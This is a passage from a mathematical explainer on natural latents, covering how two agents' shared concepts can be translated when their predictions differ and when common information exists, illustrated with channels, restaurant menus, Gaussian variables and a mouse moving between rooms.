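| 698 | a later improvement | 0.70 | 35% |
| 96 | the improvement after that | 0.097 | 4.9% |
| 1.948 | the smallest value still possible | 0.003 | 0.15% |

With $C=96$ the guarantee is useful, but only for latents that were already nearly perfect. An empty $\Delta$ doesn't satisfy it. If the observables share 3 bits, as the chunks of the toy gas do, a latent with a total error of at most 0.096 bits must contain at least 2.9 bits.

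Theorem 4 gives no useful bound for the coin at this number of flips. The exact bias has a total error of about 1 bit, so the theorem guarantees a deterministic latent with an error of at most 96 bits, but a constant has an error of only 3.9 bits. The constant's error would exceed 96 bits only with about $10^{58}$ flips in each batch. Alice can do far better than the bound by dividing the overall frequency of heads in the 2,000 flips into about fifteen equal ranges. The range that contains the frequency is a function of the data, and a direct calculation gives it a total error of about 1.3 bits.

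She found that latent because she knew what a coin is. For unfamiliar data, the theorem shows that a good $\Delta$ exists but gives no practical way to construct it, which is why Lorell lists a constructive proof among the next goals. The agents could in principle try every way of grouping the joint states of the observables. With three values per observable, there are nine joint states and 21,147 groupings, but with ten values each, there are about $5\times10^{115}$ groupings.

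## What if the two agents' predictions differ?

The theorems so far assume that Alice and Bob give every state of the observables exactly the same probability. Two agents who learned from different finite samples will almost never do this. In the original motivation, given in *Why Care About Natural Latents?* (johnswentworth, 2024), Alice and Bob find only that their betting odds are "roughly the same". So we would like a version of Theorem 1 in which a small difference in predictions adds only a small error to the translation.

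Theorem 1 is harder to apply if the two agents' predictions differ at all. To construct the joint distribution that links the two latents, we first draw the data, which can now come from either Alice's distribution $P$ or Bob's distribution $Q$. The theorem holds in both cases, but all its errors must be computed under the same distribution. Alice knows her redundancy errors only under $P$, and Bob knows his mediation error only under $Q$.

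### A channel that copies or scrambles

The standard counterexample comes from johnswentworth (2024), in *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures*. A random string of a million bits, $X_1$, goes into a channel, and another million bits, $X_2$, come out. There are two theories about the channel. Under $P_0$ it copies, so $X_2=X_1$. Under $Q_0$ it scrambles, so $X_2$ is random and has nothing to do with $X_1$. Alice is nearly sure that it copies and Bob is nearly sure that it scrambles, but each gives the other's theory a probability of $2^{-50}$, about one in a quadrillion:

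$$P=(1-2^{-50})\,P_0+2^{-50}\,Q_0,\qquad Q=2^{-50}\,P_0+(1-2^{-50})\,Q_0.$$

The KL divergence between these distributions is about 50 bits in either direction. Under Alice's distribution, the strings almost always match. She gives each matching pair a probability of about $2^{-1{,}000{,}000}$. Bob gives it about $2^{-50}$ times as much, because in his view a match nearly always means that the channel copied, so the base-2 logarithm of the ratio is 50. Under Bob's distribution, the strings almost never match, and Alice's probability for each non-matching pair is smaller than his by a factor of $2^{50}$.

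Alice uses the string $X_1$ as her latent. It is an exact mediator because it is one of the observables, and $X_1$ determines it exactly. The channel's output $X_2$ also determines it unless the channel scrambled, which has probability $2^{-50}$ and leaves a million bits unknown, so her error is about a million bits times $2^{-50}$. Bob uses a constant, which either observable determines. His mediation error is the information he thinks the strings share, which is also about a million bits times $2^{-50}$.

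| | Alice | Bob |
|---|---|---|
| Latent | the string $X_1$ | a constant |
| $\varepsilon_{med}$ in the owner's distribution (bits) | 0 | $9\times10^{-10}$ |
| $\varepsilon_{red}$ in the owner's distribution (bits) | $9\times10^{-10}$ | 0 |
| Information about the data (bits) | 1,000,000 | 0 |

Each latent is almost perfectly natural judged by its owner's predictions, but Alice's contains a million bits and Bob's contains none. When the agents agreed on predictions, they could each compute their own errors and add them up. Here the sum would be about $2\times10^{-9}$ bits, but the true uncertainty about Alice's latent given Bob's is a million bits.

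Theorem 1 still holds. Bob's constant has a mediation error of about a million bits under Alice's distribution, and Alice's string has a redundancy error of about a million bits under Bob's. The bound is therefore about a million bits in both cases, which is correct but not useful.

The example also works with other numbers. With a channel of $N$ bits and a weight of $2^{-M}$ on the other theory, the errors are about $N/2^M$ bits and the divergence is about $M$ bits. $N$ can be far larger than $M$ while keeping the errors small, as long as it stays well below $2^M$. So no general theorem can bound the mismatch between natural latents by a fixed multiple of their errors and the KL divergence.

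### Is 50 bits a small difference?

Several readers replied that nothing had gone wrong. One, commenting on *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures*, wrote that the two agents live in "very epistemically different worlds" and should be expected to have different concepts. Another compared them to neuroscientists with two rival theories of the brain. A short paper describing one decisive experiment could overturn how they divide up the whole subject, though it contains far less information than a brain.

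The readers are right about this example. If Alice and Bob bet on whether the first bit out of the channel will equal the first bit in, Alice is almost certain that it will, while Bob gives it even odds. They disagree just as badly about every other bit, so they fail the "roughly the same odds" test on the simplest bets available. 50 bits is small only compared with a million, since it means that a single observation would, on average, shift the odds between the two agents' distributions by a factor of about $2^{50}$.

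*Minimal Motivation of Natural Latents* calls tiny mixtures "the main remaining loophole" in the theory, but notes that the agents could in principle resolve the resulting disagreement by experiment, because their predictions differ. One transmission is enough if the channel works the same way every time. If the strings match, Bob's odds in favour of copying rise from $2^{-50}$ to $2^{999{,}950}$.

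Two agents can share a concept even when their predictions diverge widely. In the toy gas with eight thermostat settings, suppose Alice and Bob agree about everything except the gas's composition. Alice thinks each molecule has a 1% chance of being argon, and Bob thinks the chance is 1.1%. If the two chunks contain a million molecules between them, the KL divergence is about 68 bits, which is more than in the channel example. But the average kinetic energy of the molecules doesn't depend on which of them are argon, so both agents still expect the two chunks to give the same temperature, and their natural latents match perfectly.

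So we can't tell from the divergence alone whether the latents will match. The 68 bits are spread over a million molecules and are unrelated to what the chunks share. The 50 bits all concern whether the channel copies, which alone determines what its two ends share.

Wentworth and Lorell defend KL divergence as a principled measure because it fits the information-theoretic and thermodynamic methods they hope to use later, but they concede that some other measure of closeness might be the right one here.

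### Agents who nearly agree

One alternative is the **total variation distance**, the largest gap between the probabilities that two distributions give to any one event:

$$t=\max_E\,|P(E)-Q(E)|.$$

If $t=0.01$, the probabilities Alice and Bob assign to any event differ by at most one percentage point. In the channel example, $t$ is within about $2\times10^{-15}$ of its maximum value, 1.

With this measure we can repair Theorem 1. The argument is a derivation from standard facts about entropy, not a published theorem.

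To see how the redundancy errors of Alice's latent change when the data come from Bob's distribution instead of hers, we keep her rule for computing the latent from the data. Adding a latent computed by the same rule to both distributions leaves the total variation distance between them unchanged, and ignoring a variable can't increase it. *A Rate-Distortion Based Secrecy System with Side Information at the Decoders* (2014) lists both facts as standard properties. The two joint distributions of Alice's latent and one observable are therefore at most $t$ apart.

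The other ingredient is a continuity bound from Alhejji (2019), in *A Tight Uniform Continuity Bound for Equivocation*, where "equivocation" is an older name for conditional entropy. If a variable has $m$ possible values, then moving a distance $t$ changes its conditional entropy by at most

$$c(t)=t\log_2(m-1)+h(t),$$

where $h(t)$ is the entropy of a yes-or-no event with probability $t$. The number of possible values of the observable doesn't appear, which is fortunate, because a chunk of gas has an absurd number of possible states. The formula applies for $t$ up to $1-1/m$, and *Some Problems Concerning Quantum Channels and Entropies* (2023) notes that for every such $t$ some pair of distributions reaches the bound.

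Now apply Theorem 1 inside Bob's distribution. His mediation error needs no correction there, and each of Alice's redundancy errors has grown by at most $c(t)$, so

$$H_Q(\Lambda^A\mid\Lambda^B)\;\le\;I_Q(X_1;X_2\mid\Lambda^B)+H_P(\Lambda^A\mid X_1)+H_P(\Lambda^A\mid X_2)+2\,c(t).$$

The subscripts show which agent's distribution each quantity comes from. To draw the data from Alice's distribution instead, we move the left side back, which adds another $c(t)$ to the right side. Either way, the two agents can again compute their own errors separately and add them, provided they know an upper limit on $t$.

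The cost of disagreement, $2\,c(t)$, depends heavily on how much Alice's latent contains:

| Alice's latent | Added error at $t=1\%$ (bits) | At $t=0.1\%$ | At $t=0.0001\%$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 values | 0.16 | 0.023 | 0.00004 |
| 8 values, like the toy gas | 0.22 | 0.028 | 0.00005 |
| A 1,000-bit string | 20 | 2.0 | 0.002 |
| A million-bit string | 20,000 | 2,000 | 2.0 |

This is reassuring for small latents. *Two Classical Answers to What Do Two Variables Share* (2026) considers a fair bit and a copy that has a 1% chance of being replaced by a fresh coin flip. The two variables would have an exact natural latent without this noise, but with it, no informative function of one exactly equals a function of the other, which the post describes as "essentially the tiny-mixtures problem". However, the noise moves the distribution by only $t=0.005$ and gives the original bit a redundancy error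 of 0.045 bits, exactly what the continuity bound allows, so an agent that accepted approximate latents would hardly notice the difference.

The growth with size doesn't come from a loose proof. Suppose Alice keeps her view of the million-bit channel, but Bob's view is now much closer to hers. He thinks the channel copies with probability 99% and scrambles with probability 1%. His latent is the string if the two ends match and a blank if they don't, which makes it a mediator with practically no error. Under his distribution the latent is blank 1% of the time, and a blank leaves all million bits of Alice's string unknown, so the average uncertainty is 10,000 bits. The derivation gives almost the same number if we track the redundancy errors separately, because the input determines Alice's latent whatever the channel does.

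This example partly answers the readers' objection. The uncertainty is 10,000 bits, even though the two agents never differ by more than one percentage point on any bet and the KL divergence between them is under half a bit in both directions. Those differences are too small for us to say that the agents are describing different worlds.

### Counting mistakes instead of bits

But the 10,000-bit average is misleading. Anyone who reads Bob's latent recovers Alice's string perfectly 99% of the time, and the whole average comes from the rare cases when the latent is blank, as it did for the 1,000-bit string earlier.

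If we count mistakes instead, the bound no longer depends on the size of the latent. Suppose Alice's latent is a reading $f_1(X_1)$ of one observable, and a second reading $f_2(X_2)$ nearly always agrees with it. Let $d$ be the probability Bob assigns to the two readings differing. If Bob's latent is an exact mediator, someone who sees it can guess Alice's reading with error probability at most $d$.

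The proof is a softer version of the argument about two thermometers that always agree. Fix Bob's latent at $\lambda$, which makes the two readings independent, and let $a_v$ and $b_v$ be the probabilities that they take the value $v$. The chance that the readings match is

$$\sum_v a_v\,b_v\;\le\;\max_v a_v,$$

because the $b_v$ add up to 1. The right side is the chance that the best guess of Alice's reading is correct. Averaging over $\lambda$, the guess is right at least as often as the readings match. (If Bob's mediation error is $\varepsilon$ bits instead of zero, Pinsker's inequality, which limits total variation in terms of KL divergence, adds at most $0.59\sqrt{\varepsilon}$ to the probability of a mistake.)

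Since $d$ is the probability of a single event, it exceeds the probability Alice assigns to that event by at most $t$. If she thinks her readings differ 0.1% of the time and $t$ is 1%, the guess is wrong at most 1.1% of the time, whether the latent is one bit or a million bits.

Alice doesn't need to know $t$. She can describe her two readings to Bob in terms of the observables, which they share, and ask what odds he would give on the readings being different. He can answer without having any such concept, because the bet is only about data. In the gas example, $t$ is greater than 0.99999, because a count of the argon atoms would almost certainly show which agent was right, and the continuity bound is useless at that distance. But Bob would bet heavily on the two temperature readings being the same, and his answer is enough to guarantee the translation. For the original million-bit channel,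 he would bet just as heavily on Alice's two readings being different, so she would know that she had no guarantee.

### Choosing latents that survive a change in beliefs

Wentworth and Lorell looked for a different kind of repair, one that keeps the KL divergence and is more selective about the latents. Alice and Bob could have used natural latents other than Alice's string and Bob's constant.

The first attempt used a construction from *Calculating Natural Latents via Resampling*, which builds a latent by redrawing each observable from its distribution given all the others. For the channel, Alice redraws the input given the output and the output given the input, and almost always gets the original string twice. Bob almost always gets two new random strings. Very occasionally, one of them gets the kind of result the other expects. Alice and Bob disagree about which values will turn up, but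 if shown two matching strings, both would conclude that the channel had copied its input.

In July 2024 Wentworth and Lorell added a general bound to the tiny-mixtures post. If there are $n$ observables, and $P[\Lambda\mid X]$ and $Q[\Lambda\mid X]$ are the two agents' rules for producing the resampled latent, then

$$\mathbb{E}_P\Big[D_{KL}\big(P[\Lambda\mid X]\,\|\,Q[\Lambda\mid X]\big)\Big]\;\le\;n\,D_{KL}(P\,\|\,Q).$$

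The proof takes one observable at a time. By the chain rule, the disagreement about how to redraw $X_i$ equals the disagreement about all the data minus the disagreement about the other observables. Dropping the subtracted term and summing over the $n$ observables gives the bound. Wentworth and Lorell call the result mediocre because the dropped terms are usually large. For the channel, they are zero because both agents think each string on its own is uniformly random, so the bound of $2\times50=100$ bits is exact.

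A hundred bits is small compared with a million, but it still means that when Alice's rule produces its usual value, Bob's rule applied to the same data has a chance of about $2^{-100}$ of producing that value. The result limits how differently the agents would set up their latents, but it doesn't establish whether one latent's value can be worked out from the other's.

Requiring the latent to stay natural as the agent's beliefs change works better. *A Robust Natural Latent Over A Mixed Distribution Is Natural*, from August 2024, started from the question of what makes a marker's redness and a car's redness the same thing. It considers a mixture of distributions, $P=\sum_j\alpha_jP_j$, and one fixed rule for computing a latent from the data. According to its theorem, if the latent is natural over the mixture and stays natural when the weights $\alpha_j$ change, then it is natural over each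 $P_j$.

"Remains so" can mean that the errors are at most $\varepsilon$ for every choice of weights. The theorem is then immediate, because one choice puts all the weight on $P_j$. The post calls this version trivial and then considers a weaker one, in which the errors are small at the actual weights and have zero slope there, so slightly different weights would barely change them.

The argument works for redundancy, even without the condition on slopes. The error over the mixture is at least the weighted average of the errors over its parts, so no part can have an error above $\varepsilon/\alpha_j$. This bound is weak for parts with tiny weights. For example, Alice's string has an error of $9\times10^{-10}$ bits over the mixture, and dividing by the scrambling channel's weight of $2^{-50}$ gives a bound of a million bits, which is the error the string actually has if the channel scrambles.

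The argument fails for mediation. The proof averages over one part of the mixture but takes logarithms of the probabilities in another, then treats the two parts as the same. A pair of bits gives a counterexample to the conclusion. If "$X_2$ equals $X_1$" and "$X_2$ is the opposite of $X_1$" are mixed in equal proportions, the bits are independent, so a constant latent has no mediation error. The slope is also zero, because a shift in either direction creates the same amount of dependence. But within each part the bits determine each other, so the constant has an error of one bit.

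The trivial version is sound and is enough to handle the channel. The latent is defined as the string if the two ends match and a blank if they don't. Given this latent, the two ends are practically independent, and someone who sees one end is unsure only whether the channel copied. That uncertainty is never more than one bit, whatever weight is given to copying. Alice's string and Bob's constant both fail this test, each with an error of about a million bits when that weight is at one extreme.

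Once Alice has a latent that is also natural over Bob's distribution, Theorem 1 applies to that distribution without correction. At weights of $2^{-50}$, the new latent has smaller errors than the originals, about $5\times10^{-14}$ bits for both agents. This construction also resembles what one reader of the tiny-mixtures post thought a sensible agent would do. People with two incompatible hypotheses keep a separate set of concepts for each, rather than blending them into one set, and try to find out which hypothesis applies.

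To use this, Alice has to know which alternatives to guard against. She can check any theories she has thought of, but Bob may believe one she hasn't. Wentworth and Lorell also consider evaluating both latents against the true distribution of the environment, so that the theorem no longer depends on the agents' own predictions. The conditions would then be hard to check, because neither agent knows the true distribution.

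### Program lengths instead of probabilities

The most thorough repair drops the assumption that the agents share probabilities. *A Solomonoff Inductor Walks Into a Bar*, from July 2024, concerns agents who explain their data by finding the shortest programs that reproduce it. (A Solomonoff inductor is an idealised agent that considers every program and gives shorter ones more weight.) In its example, a customer in a foreign bar points to an unfamiliar drink and says "one of those", and the bartender brings what the customer expected. The puzzle is how they settled on the same category after one or two examples.

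This version replaces entropy with the **Kolmogorov complexity** $K(x)$, the length in bits of the shortest program that outputs the string $x$. Similarly, $K(y\mid x)$ is the length of the shortest program that outputs $y$ when given $x$. If $K(y\mid x)$ is small, a short program can compute $y$ from $x$.

The observables are now particular strings $x_1,\dots,x_n$, and a latent is a string that serves as a shared part of the programs for them. Each $x_i$ also gets a private string $\phi_i$ for its own details, and the machine must output $x_i$ when it runs on $\Lambda$ and $\phi_i$ together. The two conditions are:

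- $\Lambda$ is a mediator if the combined length of $\Lambda,\phi_1,\dots,\phi_n$ is within $\varepsilon$ bits of the shortest that reproduces all the strings.
- $\Lambda'$ is a redund if, for each $i$ separately, the combined length of $\Lambda'$ and some private string $\phi'_i$ is within $\varepsilon'$ bits of the shortest that reproduces $x_i$.

Suppose $x_1$ and $x_2$ both contain the same long random string $s$, and each also contains a random string of its own. Then $s$ meets both conditions. An empty latent isn't a mediator, because $s$ would have to be encoded twice, once for $x_1$ and once for $x_2$. A latent that contains both $s$ and the random string unique to $x_1$ isn't a redund, because the extra string wastes space in a program that only has to produce $x_2$.

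The conclusion is the counterpart of Theorem 1. If $\Lambda$ is a mediator and $\Lambda'$ is a redund over the same strings, then

$$K(\Lambda'\mid\Lambda)\;\le\;O\big(\varepsilon+\varepsilon'+\log K(x)\big),$$

where $x$ stands for all the strings together and $O$ hides a constant factor. So a short program computes the redund from the mediator. If both latents meet both conditions, short programs translate in both directions. The proof repeats the diagrams used for Theorem 1, with program lengths in place of entropies. The logarithm pays for bookkeeping such as recording where one string stops and the next begins.

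Tiny mixtures do little harm here because the latent depends on the strings the channel actually produced, and no longer on what each agent expected beforehand. If the two strings match, storing one string and copying it takes about a million fewer bits than storing both. Because Bob doubts copying, he needs about 50 bits to write "copy" in his programming language, but he still saves 999,950 bits, and his latent has to contain the string. If the strings don't match, Alice needs about 50 extra bits instead, and neither latent contains a string. A comment under *Minimal Motivation of Natural Latents* adds the difference between the agents' priors, in bits, to the other errors. A footnote in the bar post treats agents with different machines the same way, by adding the length of the program that lets one machine simulate the other.

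An error of fifty bits is negligible for a latent of a million bits, but it makes the bound useless for a temperature with eight possible values. The same is true of the logarithmic term, which is about 20 bits here even before the hidden constant. One reader asked what that constant depends on. This version therefore doesn't help with small concepts unless many of them are combined. Kolmogorov complexity is also uncomputable, so agents can't check the conditions exactly, although they may be able to show that a latent fails them by finding a shorter program.

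A reviewer commenting under the post praises the result but notes the lack of rigorous examples of such latents. The reviewer tentatively suggests running one complex program on several random inputs, with the program itself as the latent for the outputs. This construction needs a further condition, because a program can be complex due to its special treatment of one rare input, and its ordinary outputs would then contain no trace of that complexity. The shared string $s$ avoids this problem because it appears in full in every output.

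The more serious objection is that both agents must still have the same data. The bar post assumes that the customer and the bartender have observed all the same drinks, and calls this its "most egregious simplification". In one respect, this assumption is stronger than the one it replaces. Two doctors who trained in different hospitals could make the same predictions without having seen any of the same patients, but the algorithmic theorem applies only to strings that both agents have seen. A reader of *Minimal Motivation of Natural Latents* objects that two agents hardly ever get the same data.

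The theorem can allow for some difference. If it takes $k$ bits to describe how to turn Bob's strings into Alice's, and another $k$ bits to turn hers into his, we can add the corrections to his private strings. His latent then mediates her data with an error at most about $2k$ bits larger than before. A few misread characters in a long document would add very little to the error. But if two cameras photograph the same room from opposite corners, the corrections could be as long as the pictures themselves.

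## When is there a natural latent to share?

The uniqueness theorems assume that a latent is natural or nearly natural. Whether such a latent exists depends only on the distribution of the observables, so Alice and Bob can find out before either chooses a latent.

### Two menus with no dish in common

Suppose a restaurant serves a sea menu on 60% of evenings and a farm menu on the other 40%. The kitchen picks a starter and a main course from that evening's menu, independently of each other. Let $X_1$ be the starter and $X_2$ the main course, with these joint probabilities:

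| | Cod | Lobster | Lamb | Beef |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Oysters** | 0.32 | 0.08 | 0 | 0 |
| **Prawns** | 0.16 | 0.04 | 0 | 0 |
| **Pâté** | 0 | 0 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| **Egg** | 0 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

The menu is an exact natural latent. Either course reveals it, and once we know the menu, the starter gives no further information about the main course.

Every exact natural latent has this form. Wentworth and Lorell show directly from the definitions that an exact natural latent exists if and only if there are functions with $f_1(X_1)=f_2(X_2)$ in every possible case, and $X_1$ and $X_2$ are independent given this common value. The functions follow from redundancy, and the independence follows from mediation. For the table, this means that we can reorder the rows and columns so that the nonzero entries form separate rectangular blocks, with the rows inside each block proportional to one another.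 The rows are proportional if, for any two rows and two columns of a block, the products along the two diagonals are equal. Here $0.32\times0.04=0.08\times0.16$.

The nonzero cells determine the blocks. Oysters can come with cod, so $f_1(\text{oysters})=f_2(\text{cod})$. Prawns can also come with cod, so $f_1(\text{prawns})$ has the same value. By the same reasoning along rows and columns, a redund must take a single value on each connected set of nonzero cells. The name of the block is therefore the largest redund, and it remains only to check whether it is also a mediator.

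Small changes to the restaurant can break either part of the condition. Suppose the kitchen stops serving lobster after prawns and serves it more often after oysters, so that each dish is as common as before. The menu is still the largest redund, but it now has a mediation error of about 0.08 bits, so no exact natural latent exists. Or suppose one evening in a thousand a waiter brings cod to someone who had the pâté. That new entry joins the two blocks, so only a constant is now an exact redund. People would still say the restaurant has two menus, though, and the menu the starter came from is a natural latent with errors of only about 0.01 bits in total.

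### The most we can extract and the least that explains

Two measures from the 1970s make the existence condition quantitative. Gács and Körner's common information, from 1973, is the entropy of the largest redund:

$$C_{GK}(X_1;X_2)=\max\{H(\Lambda): H(\Lambda\mid X_1)=H(\Lambda\mid X_2)=0\}.$$

For the original restaurant it is 0.97 bits, the entropy of a 60/40 choice. *Assisted Common Information with an Application to Secure Two-Party Sampling* (Prabhakaran and Prabhakaran, 2012) describes the less strict problem that Gács and Körner started from. Two people observe a long series of independent pairs, one seeing every $X_1$ and the other every $X_2$. Each computes something from their own series, and the results need only match with high probability. The most they can extract per pair is still $C_{GK}$, so neither using a long series nor allowing rare mismatches increases it.

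Wyner's common information, from 1975, is the least information about the data that a mediator can contain:

$$C_W(X_1;X_2)=\min\{I(\Lambda;X_1,X_2): I(X_1;X_2\mid\Lambda)=0\}.$$

$C_W$ also has a practical meaning, described in *Common Information and Non-Interactive Correlation Distillation* (Tan, 2021). Suppose two machines that can't communicate receive the same random bits, and one must produce the $X_1$s while the other produces the $X_2$s. $C_W$ is the smallest number of shared bits per pair that lets them imitate the real data closely. The common entropy of Kumar and colleagues counts everything in the mediator, whereas $C_W$ counts only the information the mediator contains about the data, so adding an unrelated die roll to the mediator doesn't increase $C_W$.

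A redund can contain only what the observables share, and a mediator must account for all of it, so

$$C_{GK}\;\le\;I(X_1;X_2)\;\le\;C_W.$$

According to *Privacy-Utility Tradeoffs under Constrained Data Release Mechanisms* (2017), either inequality is an equality only when the block's name is a mediator. So the three quantities are equal when an exact natural latent exists, and all three differ otherwise. For the two menus, all three are 0.97 bits.

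Now take the noisy bit from earlier, where $X_1$ is a fair bit and $X_2$ is a copy that is wrong 1% of the time. All four combinations are possible, so the table is a single block and $C_{GK}=0$. The mutual information is $1-h(0.01)\approx0.92$ bits, where $h(p)$ is again the entropy of an event with probability $p$. Wyner's best mediator is a hidden fair bit that both observables copy, each with its own error rate of about 0.5%, which makes them disagree 1% of the time. This gives

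$$C_W\approx1+h(0.01)-2\,h(0.005)\approx0.99\text{ bits}.$$

Noise that removes only 8% of the mutual information can remove everything that both sides can extract with certainty. Prabhakaran and Prabhakaran criticise the Gács–Körner measure for this kind of jump. They instead study the set of all triples $(\rho_1,\rho_2,\varepsilon_{med})$ that some latent can achieve, which they call the region of tension. The three quantities in each triple are the errors of a stochastic natural latent. Prabhakaran and Prabhakaran defined them eleven years before Wentworth and Lorell's mathematics, to bound how fast two people can generate correlated secrets from the ones they already have.

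The region doesn't jump. If two distributions of the observables are a total variation distance $t$ apart, any triple that is achievable for one is achievable for the other after we add at most

$$2\,h(t)+t\log_2 k$$

to each error, where $k$ is the number of values of whichever observable has more. The noisy bit is at distance $t=0.01$ from a perfect copy, so some latent has errors of at most 0.17 bits each. In fact $X_1$ does better, with a single error of 0.081 bits. So data that are close to having an exact natural latent do have an approximate one, although for observables with as many states as a chunk of gas this particular guarantee is far too loose to use.

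### The double Markov theorem

The older uniqueness result underlying this work concerns latents that satisfy the looser, stochastic redundancy condition exactly. $B$ denotes the name of the block.

**Double Markov theorem.** If $I(\Lambda;X_2\mid X_1)=0$ and $I(\Lambda;X_1\mid X_2)=0$, then $I(\Lambda;X_1,X_2\mid B)=0$.

So once we know the block, the latent gives no further information about the data. *Distributed Hypothesis Testing Against Dependence* (2026) and Boege's *On the Intersection and Composition properties of conditional independence* (2025) both take the result from an exercise in Csiszár and Körner's information theory textbook. The name comes from the two premises, each of which makes the three variables a Markov chain.

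*A short proof of the Gács-Körner theorem* (Csirmaz, 2023) proves this. Under the premises, $\Lambda$ has the same distribution in any two nonzero cells that share a row or a column, as in the exact case of Theorem 4. We can get from any cell of a block to any other by moving along rows and columns, so $\Lambda$ has the same distribution throughout the block.

For two agents with exact stochastic natural latents, $B$ is therefore the noise-free latent $\Delta$ that both of their latents determine.

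Statisticians have mostly studied the same fact because they want to rule such latents out. As Boege explains, if the table has only one block, a variable that satisfies both premises must be independent of the data. Statisticians call this implication the Intersection property. It guarantees, among other things, that there is a unique smallest set of variables to use when predicting a given one. With a natural latent, that set may not be unique. For example, we can predict the menu equally well from the starter or the main course.

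The theorem does not help when its premises are only nearly true. The noisy bit has a single block, so a latent that met both premises exactly would contain no information about it. But if the latent is $X_1$, the premises fail by only 0.081 bits in total, and the latent contains a whole bit. The approximate theorems avoid this problem by also using the mediation error, and by comparing one latent with another instead of with $B$. For the version with program lengths, *Copying versus self-construction in cellular automata* (2026) leaves open whether a suitable measure of common information would give an approximate double Markov theorem in general.

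### How small can the errors be?

Exact natural latents are rare. A constant is natural when the observables are independent, but any other exact natural latent needs probabilities that are exactly zero and rows that are exactly proportional. A table of randomly chosen probabilities has neither. Exact natural latents are also rare for Gaussian variables (those with a joint bell-curve distribution). *Introduction*, the opening post of a 2026 series on Gaussian natural latents, reports that unless some of the variables determine others, a latent that satisfies the redundancy conditions exactly is independent of the whole system. When none do, any value of one variable can occur with any value of the other, so there is again only one block.

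For approximate latents, one identity limits the errors. Applying the chain rule to the three variables in different orders gives

$$\rho_1+\rho_2-\varepsilon_{med}\;=\;I(\Lambda;X_1,X_2)-I(X_1;X_2),$$

which is also implicit in Prabhakaran and Prabhakaran's results. It holds for every latent and every distribution. A latent with no mediation error must contain at least $C_W$ bits about the data, so its redundancy errors add up to at least $C_W-I(X_1;X_2)$. A latent with no redundancy errors can contain at most $C_{GK}$ bits, so its mediation error is at least $I(X_1;X_2)-C_{GK}$. For the noisy bit these minimum errors are 0.07 and 0.92 bits. Perfect mediation is cheap there, and perfect redundancy means giving up the whole concept.

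Two Gaussian variables with correlation $r$ between 0 and 1 allow a complete answer. Their mutual information is $-\tfrac12\log_2(1-r^2)$, and Wyner's common information is $\tfrac12\log_2\frac{1+r}{1-r}$. The difference simplifies to

$$C_W-I(X_1;X_2)=\log_2(1+r).$$

So the more alike the two variables are, the larger the redundancy errors of an exact mediator have to be. Their total approaches one bit, or half a bit for each variable, and falls to zero only if the variables are identical. The same half bit appeared in the example of the coin with two batches of 1,000 flips. Seeing the other batch doubles the data, which halves the variance of the estimated bias, and halving the variance of a bell curve removes half a bit of uncertainty, however many flips there were to begin with.

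Accepting some mediation error helps a great deal. If the latent leaves a correlation of $s$ between the two variables, with $s$ between 0 and $r$, its mediation error is $-\tfrac12\log_2(1-s^2)$, and the smallest redundancy error it can have for both variables at once is

$$\tfrac12\log_2\frac{1+r}{1+s}.$$

At $r=0.9$, an exact mediator has two redundancy errors of 0.46 bits each. Allowing a mediation error of 0.08 bits reduces each redundancy error to 0.26 bits. All three errors are equal when $s=r/(1+r)$, at about 0.21 bits each for highly correlated variables.

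What matters for Theorem 3 is the total of the three errors, because this limits how much of one latent's information about the data another can lack. For correlations of at least one half, the total is smallest at $s=\tfrac12$:

| Correlation | Mutual information (bits) | Smallest total error (bits) | Information in that latent (bits) | Share another latent could lack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0 | – |
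| 0.9 | 1.20 | 0.55 | 1.33 | 41% |
| 0.99 | 2.83 | 0.62 | 3.03 | 20% |
| 0.9999 | 6.14 | 0.62 | 6.35 | 10% |

At a correlation of 0.5, the best latent is a constant. As the correlation rises, the total error levels off at about 0.62 bits while the latent's content keeps growing, so the error shrinks only as a proportion of the content. Deterministic latents can't achieve lower error, since $H(\Lambda\mid X_i)$ is never smaller than the corresponding $\rho_i$.

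For an object with several independent features, such as position, size and colour, the best latent tracks only the strongly correlated ones. *Introduction* describes it as reducing each of these to the same leftover correlation and ignoring the rest. That leftover correlation is one half if we minimise the total error, so a latent over features with correlations of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4 would track the first two and ignore the third. Correlations between observers tend to weaken as the observers move apart, so the post predicts that a shared concept would lose its features one at a time rather than blur all at once.

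This prediction is about a toy case, and the post itself says that the universe isn't even approximately Gaussian. Nobody has a formula for most other distributions. Prabhakaran and Prabhakaran (2014) wrote in *Tension Bounds for Information Complexity* that few techniques existed for mapping the region of tension. Bruno and Vaccaro's hardness result, which also covers Wyner's common information, suggests that no general method will be fast.

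### Two flips of a coin

The identity does give a quick way to recognise data with little to share. Since mediation error can't be negative,

$$I(\Lambda;X_1,X_2)\;\le\;I(X_1;X_2)+\rho_1+\rho_2.$$

A latent can therefore contain more than the mutual information only by having redundancy errors at least as large as the excess.

Suppose Alice and Bob see two flips of a coin whose bias could equally be anything from 0 to 1. The flips match two thirds of the time, so their mutual information is $1-h(1/3)\approx0.08$ bits. $C_{GK}$ is zero and $C_W$ is about 0.43 bits, five times the mutual information. The bias is an exact mediator and contains 0.48 bits about the flips, but its redundancy errors add up to 0.39 bits, so Theorem 3 allows another such latent to lack most of that information. Rounding the bias doesn't help. If Alice's latent is whether the bias is above one half, a single flip leaves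 0.81 bits of it unknown. The bound from Theorem 1 is then about 1.6 bits, more than the latent's entropy of one bit.

A constant has a much lower total error here, only 0.08 bits, all of it mediation error. That is almost exactly the total error of $X_1$ as a latent for the noisy bit. But $X_1$ carries one bit of information, which any other good mediator must nearly determine, while the constant carries none. The size of the errors alone doesn't distinguish these cases, so we have to compare the bound with the entropy of the latent. The uniqueness result is informative only when the bound is much smaller than that entropy.

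### A mouse in a house

Some pairs of observables have a large latent with small errors. One source is a Markov chain, a process in which the next state depends only on the current one. Wentworth and Lorell argue that if part of the chain's state changes much more slowly than the rest, the slow part should be an approximate natural latent between an earlier state and a later one.

Suppose a mouse lives in a house with eight rooms, each with 16 places to sit. Every minute, it has an even chance of staying put or running to a random place in the same room. Once in 10,000 minutes, on average, it moves to a random place in another room. $X_1$ is the mouse's exact position now, and $X_2$ is its position some time later. If the mouse has been moving this way for a long time, all positions are equally likely, and the room it is in now is a latent with 3 bits of entropy.

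The current position reveals the room exactly, which leaves two errors to compute:

| Time between observations | $\varepsilon_{med}$ (bits) | $H(\Lambda\mid X_2)$ (bits) | Bound as a share of 3 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 1.17 | 0.002 | 39% |
| 10 minutes | 0.00001 | 0.014 | 0.5% |
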